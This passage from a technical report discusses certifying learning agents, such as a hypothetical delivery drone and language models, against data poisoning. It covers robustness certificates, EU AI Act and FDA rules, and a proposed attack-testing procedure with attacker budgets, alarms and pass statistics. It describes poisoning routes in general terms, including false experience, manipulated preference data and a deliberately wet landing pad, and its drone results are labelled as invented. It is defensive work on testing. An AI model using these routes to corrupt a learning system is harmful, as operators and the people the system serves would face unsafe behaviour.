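After 500 updates these shifts could add up to 0.2. With batches of 1,000, the same number of false examples could produce the same total shift in 50 updates. The actual box is wider, because once the weights are uncertain, the gradients from honest examples are uncertain too. The method also assumes the worst for every weight at the same time, which no real attack could achieve. So a useful guarantee often requires larger batches or less training than usual.

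The largest tests retrained only the final layers of small networks. One network learned to recognise an additional eye disease from batches of 6,000 retinal scans, 3,000 of which showed the disease. Its guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the network without this training until the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans in each batch. Another network predicted steering angles from road images, and its guaranteed accuracy worsened as the attacker became able to falsify more labels.

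The calculation usually took less than twice as long as ordinary training. A partition-and-vote method in the same paper needed 3,000 separate models to classify handwritten digits, but its guarantees were at least as strong at every attack size. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) have since tightened the boxes with mixed-integer programming, a more precise form of optimisation, and suggest combining such boxes with voting.

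All these tests used supervised learning, where each example comes with an answer. Q-learning would be harder to certify because it computes its learning targets from its own estimates. Uncertain weights would make the targets uncertain, which would widen the box further at the next update.

### What a certificate leaves open

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certificates may give users a false sense of security. All four authors build certificates themselves and worked on the differential-privacy defence. They write mainly about evasion, but most of their objections also apply to poisoning.

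A certificate guarantees that an answer won't change, but not that the answer is right. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input would receive a certificate for every input. If 35 of 50 policies voted to fly at a person, that choice would be as well protected as the same 35 votes to stop. Certificates also cover only the kinds of attack in their assumptions. For image classifiers, these are usually small changes to pixels, so a rotated image may not be covered.

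Methods that calculate with ranges also need too much time and memory for complex networks. Attackers may be able to use the certificates to narrow their search, because certificates show where an attack can't succeed. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They also worry more broadly that operators who trust a guarantee may neglect other protections.

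A safety specification that lists the forbidden actions in each critical state largely resolves the objection about wrong answers, because the operator can check that the winning action is safe before relying on the certificate. As with SafeAdapt, this depends on a complete list of states and genuine observations.

Partition-and-vote certificates allow an altered trajectory to contain anything, but the operator mainly has to establish how many trajectories an attacker could alter. Wu and colleagues warn against relying on their guarantee when that number may be large. An operator could instead group the data by user account, so that each account affected only one policy, however many trajectories it supplied. The 35–15 vote would then withstand nine malicious accounts. This would offer almost no protection unless accounts were hard to obtain, because an attacker could otherwise open more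 than nine.

Certificates can also understate how well a defence works in practice. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested a vote among 20 small language models after an attacker had manipulated 10% of the preference data used to train them. The attack succeeded in 9 to 49% of cases against a single model and in at most 6% against the vote, across four target topics and two settings for the randomness of the output. Manipulating a tenth of the data can alter all 20 groups, so a certificate based on counting altered groups could not have guaranteed this result. But the test used one known attack, and a new one designed for the voting system might succeed more often.

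## Testing for deliberate exploitation in certification

When an agent keeps learning, a certifier has to judge policies that don't exist yet, and an attacker may influence which of them the agent reaches. European and American regulators let manufacturers get advance approval for changes they can describe, but the rules give much less guidance on changes that an attacker chooses. A test for attacker-chosen changes has to examine the learning rule as well as the policy it has produced so far.

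### What the rules require

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act treats feedback loops and attacks separately. It applies to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices as well as software for hiring, credit scoring and running power grids. If a system continues to learn, its provider must reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The system must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning and evasion.

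These duties do not clearly cover every attack on adapting agents. A customer who votes on a chatbot's replies is an authorised user, and someone who makes a landing site slippery does not alter the training data set. A court might read the article broadly enough to cover both cases. The article also contains no test, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

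Under *Article 43* of the EU AI Act, a provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system needs a new assessment. Changes in a learning system are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the first assessment must have covered those changes. For most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including power grids, the provider carries out this assessment itself, without an outside body.

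These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The exemption for learning systems is unchanged, but other amendments affect adapting agents:

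- A system already on the market when the duties start has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. (Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) The regulation doesn't say whether learning a new policy counts as a change of design. If it doesn't, a company could release a learner in November 2027 and let it adapt for years without meeting Article 15.
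- A system that satisfies certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a general EU law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This could leave a gap if assessors look mainly for conventional break-ins, because an attacker can poison an adapting agent without breaking into anything.
- "AI systems that learn from their environment" now form a separate category for outside assessment bodies, which must state the categories they want to assess. The EU therefore treats such systems as a distinct field of expertise, although the regulation doesn't explain how to test them.

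The US has a more developed procedure for medical devices. Under a December 2022 law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new application. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review, and is not binding. A plan has to describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. The December 2024 edition of the guidance states that plans can cover changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning.

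FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) reports that a plan should contain only a "limited number" of changes, each specific enough to verify. That suits a model whose maker retrains it twice a year on new scans, but it is poorly suited to an agent that could learn a vast number of policies, because the maker can say what may change but can't list every result. According to Healthcare Dive, the maker should also state whether changes will be the same on every device or differ by clinic or patient. This matters for security because an attacker who wants to steer a device that adapts to one clinic has to influence only that clinic.

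One American rule does prevent a series of products from drifting further and further from anything the FDA has reviewed. Makers can often bring a new device to market by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, the comparison must use the version from before those changes.

As Rushby noted, aviation software guidelines are written for fixed algorithms, which leaves little room for a controller that learns in flight. The AI Act applies to aircraft only indirectly. Since July 2026, EU law has required the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. Article 43 is not among those requirements, so the maker of a learning autopilot can't rely on the exemption in that article.

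The most direct description of the threat is *Adaptive-learning and continuous-learning exploitation*, an entry in a voluntary catalogue of threats and controls from FINOS, a foundation that promotes open-source software in finance. The entry covers agents that refine their own prompts and settings based on the results of earlier tasks. An adversary who systematically feeds these agents misleading signals can gradually skew their behaviour.

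The entry, still labeled a development version, lists three controls: filtering documents from knowledge bases, grading data quality, and restricting access to data stores. These would keep out some false material. They would do little against someone who uses an ordinary account to produce real but misleading outcomes, and none of them tests how the agent learns.

### Natural drift and chosen change

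Before approval, assessors test the policy that exists at the time. An agent that updated every two hours, as Cursor Tab does, would go through about 4,380 more versions in the following year, none of which the original tests covered.

When providers test whether systems cope with changing conditions, they usually use changes that no attacker designed. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes robustness to attacks from robustness to natural shifts in data, such as those that follow when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. It counts feedback loops among the causes of natural shifts. Article 15 of the Act makes a similar division, covering feedback loops in its paragraph on errors and faults, and poisoning in its paragraph on attacks. Steering an adapting agent is an attack that works through a feedback loop, so a robustness team and a security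 team could each finish their tests without trying it.

A checklist for the same article, Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, includes a yes-or-no item on whether the provider has completed robustness tests under difficult or imperfect conditions. A provider could truthfully answer yes after testing only with random sensor noise. The FDA's definition of test data has a similar limitation, because the data should represent the intended patients and settings, and an attacker deliberately chooses data that don't.

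Suppose a drone learns a dangerous landing manoeuvre only after 20 slippery landings in a row, and one natural landing in ten is slippery. The chance that any given 20 landings are all slippery is one in 10²⁰. A test that copied natural conditions would practically never produce this sequence, but an attacker could produce it in a few days by keeping the landing pad wet.

An attacker could also use false experience to push a policy beyond the changes that the provider determined in advance. The legal exemption would then no longer cover the policy, and the provider would probably need a new assessment but wouldn't know it. A declared adaptation limit would help, because software can check after each update whether the policy is still within it.

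### A test of the learning rule

The procedure below is a proposal based on the attacks and defences in the earlier sections, and is not part of any law or standard. The example throughout is a hypothetical drone that learns from its deliveries.

The provider starts by declaring what can change after deployment (weights, control settings or stored context) and every channel through which outsiders can influence those changes. For the drone, these channels might be the landing surface, customer ratings, position signals and the behaviour of other drones. The provider also declares the learning rate, how often the system updates and any limits on adaptation.

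It must also state how long the agent will learn before the operator reviews the policy and either accepts it as the new reference or restores the old one. Suppose this period is 30 days for the drone. Without a limit on this period, no finite test would be long enough, because a patient attacker could continue after the test ended. The provider would instead need a guarantee that holds indefinitely, such as a safe parameter region.

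Next, the provider and the certifier agree on a safety specification, such as a list of forbidden actions in critical states. After each update in the test, the testers copy the policy, put the copy in every listed state with accurate observations, and record which action it picks. If they waited for an accident instead, they would miss unsafe choices in states that the agent seldom visits, as in the Poisoned Apple experiment. By using accurate observations, they can tell whether the policy itself has changed or false inputs are only deceiving the agent temporarily.

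The next step is to define the attacker's access and budget. The budget should be in practical units, because a certifier can judge whether 20 customer accounts or two hours a day at a landing site are within a real attacker's means, but can't easily judge a total reward change of 5,000. Each channel should have a separate amount, and the testers should also try the channels in combination. The budget should also include a limit on how many times the attacker may start again, since an attack that works once in 100 attempts has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries.

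The testers then run several attackers, plus random disturbances for comparison:

| Attacker | What it knows | Does it respond to the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Random disturbance | Nothing | No |
| Fixed | The environment and the specification | No |
| Adaptive | Also what the agent does | Yes |
| Fully informed | Also the learning rule, the current weights and the alarm thresholds | Yes |

Sasnauskas and colleagues' tests showed that a system that resists one type of attacker may not resist another. Comparing the attackers also helps the provider choose a remedy. Guarding the weights and alarm thresholds more closely is worthwhile if only the fully informed attacker succeeds, but secrecy will not help much if the fixed attacker succeeds too.

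Every attacker should look for the easiest way to produce any forbidden action, instead of aiming for one target policy. The testers develop the attackers on practice copies of the agent and use fresh copies for the final runs. Each final run lasts the full 30 days, because an attacker may spend the first three weeks making changes that look harmless.

A failed attack is weak evidence of security unless the attacker is competent, and Zhang and colleagues' learned attacker, used alone, missed attacks that worked. Testers should therefore first show that each attacker can corrupt an undefended version of the agent. Where the convex attackability test applies, they can use it as a second check. If it predicts an attack that needs little manipulation and the testers find none, they should improve their attacker before passing the system.

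### What to measure

Whether the agent ever became unsafe is only part of the result. The testers should also record these measures:

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Smallest successful budget | Raise the budget in steps until an attacker produces an unsafe policy |
| Time to detection | Count from the first manipulation until an alarm sounds or a reviewer notices |
| Recovery | Stop the attack, continue honest learning, and time the return to a safe policy |
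| Benign adaptation retained | Compare the gains from honest learning with and without the defences |

Detection is useful only if it comes early enough for the operator to respond before the policy becomes unsafe. Testers should report the share of runs in which the alarm came early enough, since an average could hide runs where it came too late. Runs with no alarm must stay in the results. Testers must also count false alarms in honest runs, because a detector that always sounds an alarm would otherwise get a perfect score.

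An agent that has stopped trying the safe action may never recover, so testers need to set a time limit after which they record that it failed to recover. If the agent adapts through stored notes, testers should also search for copies of the false content, since Yang and colleagues found that agents sometimes wrote it into new notes.

The last measure prevents a provider from passing by making the agent almost unable to learn. Testers obtain it by changing the environment in realistic ways, without an attacker, and comparing the defended learner with both an undefended learner and a frozen policy. Lyft's and Cursor's reports lack this comparison.

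Invented results for three versions of the drone illustrate how the measures work together:

| | Frozen | Undefended learner | Defended learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful budget, in hours at the landing site | None found | 6 | 40 |
| Policy becomes unsafe at that budget | – | Day 5 | Day 21 |
| Alarm at that budget | – | Day 9 | Day 12 |
| Recovery after the attack stops | – | Not within 30 days | 3 days |
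| Gain in on-time deliveries from learning | 0 points | 10 points | 8 points |

If the declared budget is 20 hours, the undefended learner fails, while the defended learner withstands the attack and retains 80% of the gain. Even if the attacker has twice that budget, the alarm comes nine days before the first unsafe policy, so the operator has time to act. The frozen drone has the best safety results but does not improve with experience.

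The test result applies to one learning rule and one set of defences. Ordinary updates within the declared limits don't require another test, but a new reward, learning rate, update schedule, channel, base model or alarm threshold does. Repairs also require another test, such as the change Cursor's team made to Composer's reward.

### The statistics of passing

Suppose an attacker makes the agent unsafe in a fraction p of independent runs. The chance of seeing no unsafe outcome in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1%, the chance that 300 runs would all be safe is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. After 300 safe runs, a tester can therefore rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. In general, the 95% upper limit on p after n safe runs is approximately 3/n.

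| Runs without an unsafe outcome | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A run is one complete period of adaptation. The 30 days within a run don't count as 30 independent tests, because each day's policy depends on what happened before. Runs should differ in their honest experience, starting conditions and random choices. If they all use the same inaccurate simulator, more runs will not correct its errors.

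The consequences of a 1% failure rate depend on how the fleet learns. If 1,000 drones learn separately and an attacker targets each of them, about ten become unsafe. If they share one policy, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 become unsafe.

The limit covers only the attacks that the testers tried. A different attack could still succeed every time, even after 300 clean runs, so a poisoning certificate that covers every attack within its budget is valuable supporting evidence, even if that budget is small.

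Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PROSAC*, provide a statistical test that a certifier could adapt to learning systems. They designed it for image classifiers whose training is finished. An attack on a classifier has settings, such as the number and size of the steps it uses to alter an image. Feng and colleagues want a guarantee that holds whichever settings the attacker picks. For each setting, they measure R, the share of n images on which the attack turns a right answer into a wrong one, and compute

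p-value = min { e^(−nh), e × P(Bin(n, α) ≤ nR) }

h = R log(R/α) + (1 − R) log((1 − R)/(1 − α))

Here α is the highest acceptable success rate for the attack, and Bin(n, α) is the number of successes in n tries if the true rate is α. A low p-value means that so few successes would be unlikely if the true rate were above α. The model passes only if the highest p-value among all the settings is at most ζ, the accepted risk of wrongly passing an unsafe model.

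Feng and colleagues used 1,000 images in their experiments, with α at 10% and ζ at 5%. By the formula, a model passes if the attack succeeds on about 80 images or fewer at its worst setting. Trying every setting would take too long, so a search algorithm looks for the worst one. To allow for errors in the search, the full guarantee requires a threshold stricter than ζ. The test doesn't search over attack budgets, because no model could pass if the attacker could choose any budget. A verdict of "safe" therefore applies only to a particular attack with a particular budget.

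To apply the test to an adapting agent, a certifier would replace each image with a complete run and count a run as a failure if the policy ever became unsafe. With no failures, R is 0 and the first term becomes (1 − α)ⁿ, as in the simple calculation above. α would have to be far below 10%, since a certifier could hardly accept a drone that an attacker could make unsafe in one period out of ten.

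Taking the highest p-value also lets the testers run many attackers without tightening the threshold for each one. Suppose they run three attackers on each of the drone's four channels, or 12 combinations. If any combination has a failure rate above the limit, the drone can pass only if that combination passes its own test by mistake, which has a probability of at most 5%. The testers can therefore use the 5% threshold for each combination instead of dividing it by 12.

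However, Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their test limits only the risk of passing an unsafe model, not the risk of rejecting a safe one by bad luck. If the drone's true failure rate is 0.1% for every combination, a tenth of the 1% limit, it has only about a 3% chance of completing all 3,600 runs without a failure. The certifier could instead require 628 runs for each combination and allow up to two failures in each, which gives the same 95% confidence. The drone would then pass about 73% of the time, but the test would take about twice as long.

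Allowing a few failures is reasonable only if the testers examine each one. A failure may depend on conditions the attacker can choose, such as windy weather at the start of the attack. The testers should repeat the attack from the same starting conditions. If it usually works, an attacker could exploit the drone by choosing those conditions, and the low overall failure rate is misleading.

The certifier also needs to see every attempt at the test. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing one set of 300 runs, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten sets. A provider who reported only the best set could pass without improving the system. Registering the test plan in advance would make this selective reporting harder to hide.

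The test is practical for agents with a fast simulator. The 3,600 runs of 30 days add up to 108,000 simulated days, which 40 computers running at 100 times normal speed would finish in 27 days. No one could repeat such a test with real drones, so certifiers would have to use a smaller number of flights to check that the simulator is realistic. For a large language model, each run may require hours of retraining on expensive hardware. A certifier might have to accept 20 runs, which can't rule out a failure rate of 13%, and rely more heavily on limits and proofs.

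### Who should supply the attackers

The provider has the best access to the agent but the least incentive to find attacks that work. For most of the EU's listed high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system, so one company could design the learner, choose the attackers and judge whether they succeeded. An outside laboratory has a better incentive to find weaknesses, but it can't test the agent as a fully informed attacker would unless it has the learning rule and the weights.

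A sensible division of the work would be for the provider to run and publish the basic tests, and for an independent team with full access to add attackers that the provider hasn't seen. If the provider knew every attack in advance, it could train the agent to withstand only those. The certifier could also maintain a shared library of attacks, so that an attack found on one company's product would be tested on the next. Detailed results need protection, because a report on the easiest successful attack also shows readers how to carry it out.

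Provisions in the Digital Omnibus could help. If a company turns another developer's AI system into a high-risk one, the original developer must tell the company about known failure modes and provide access for testing, unless the developer had ruled out that kind of use. Each member state must also have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised environment for developing and testing AI, operating by August 2027. An independent team could run long attack tests there before a system reaches the public.

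### Attacks found after approval

A new attack reveals an important gap in the earlier results, even though they remain true. The provider should test the attack on both the approved version and the current one. Testing the approved version shows whether the learning rule was vulnerable from the start. The current version may already have learned from hostile experience, so the provider also needs to search the agent's logs for signs of the attack. These checks are possible only if the operator has kept the agent's experience and earlier versions of its policy.

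If the attack produces an unsafe policy within the declared budget, the operator should stop the agent's learning, restore a version from before any manipulation and remove the false data. Repairing the learning rule takes longer and, in the EU, may count as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment. Providers should therefore include freezing and rollback among the changes they determine in advance, so that they can do both immediately. If the attack works only above the declared budget, the approval can stand, but the certifier should check that the budget is still realistic, because an attack that requires 1,000 accounts may become affordable when accounts get cheaper.

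US law allows the FDA to require notification when a device doesn't function as intended under its change plan. In the EU, the Commission must publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on monitoring high-risk systems after release. Neither provision specifically mentions attacks that researchers have demonstrated but nobody has yet used. A certifier could close this gap by requiring providers, as a condition of approval, to report any such attack within a set number of days.

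### When a failed test should mean a frozen policy

A provider whose system fails the test can try to fix it before giving up on learning. It might narrow the adaptation limits, disconnect a vulnerable channel, review the policy more often or add a runtime guard, and then repeat the test. Freezing the policy is better when the forbidden action could cause serious, irreversible harm and the alarm doesn't reliably come before the policy becomes unsafe, or when the necessary defences remove nearly all the benefit of learning. If learning improved the defended drone's punctuality by only one point instead of eight, freezing the policy would give up that point and end the risk of poisoning.

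The frozen policy must pass its own tests under current conditions, because a policy from two years ago may no longer suit worn motors or a changed city. An attacker can still deceive a frozen agent with false inputs, the kind of attack that Feng and colleagues' test covers. If no frozen version of the learned policy is safe enough, the operator must use a conventional controller or withdraw the system.

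The policy also has to stay frozen. If the operator retrains the drone every month on its own flight records, the attack test applies to that retraining, including any human inspection of the data. Testers would give inspectors records containing the attackers' changes and measure how often the inspectors found the changes before the new policy went into service.
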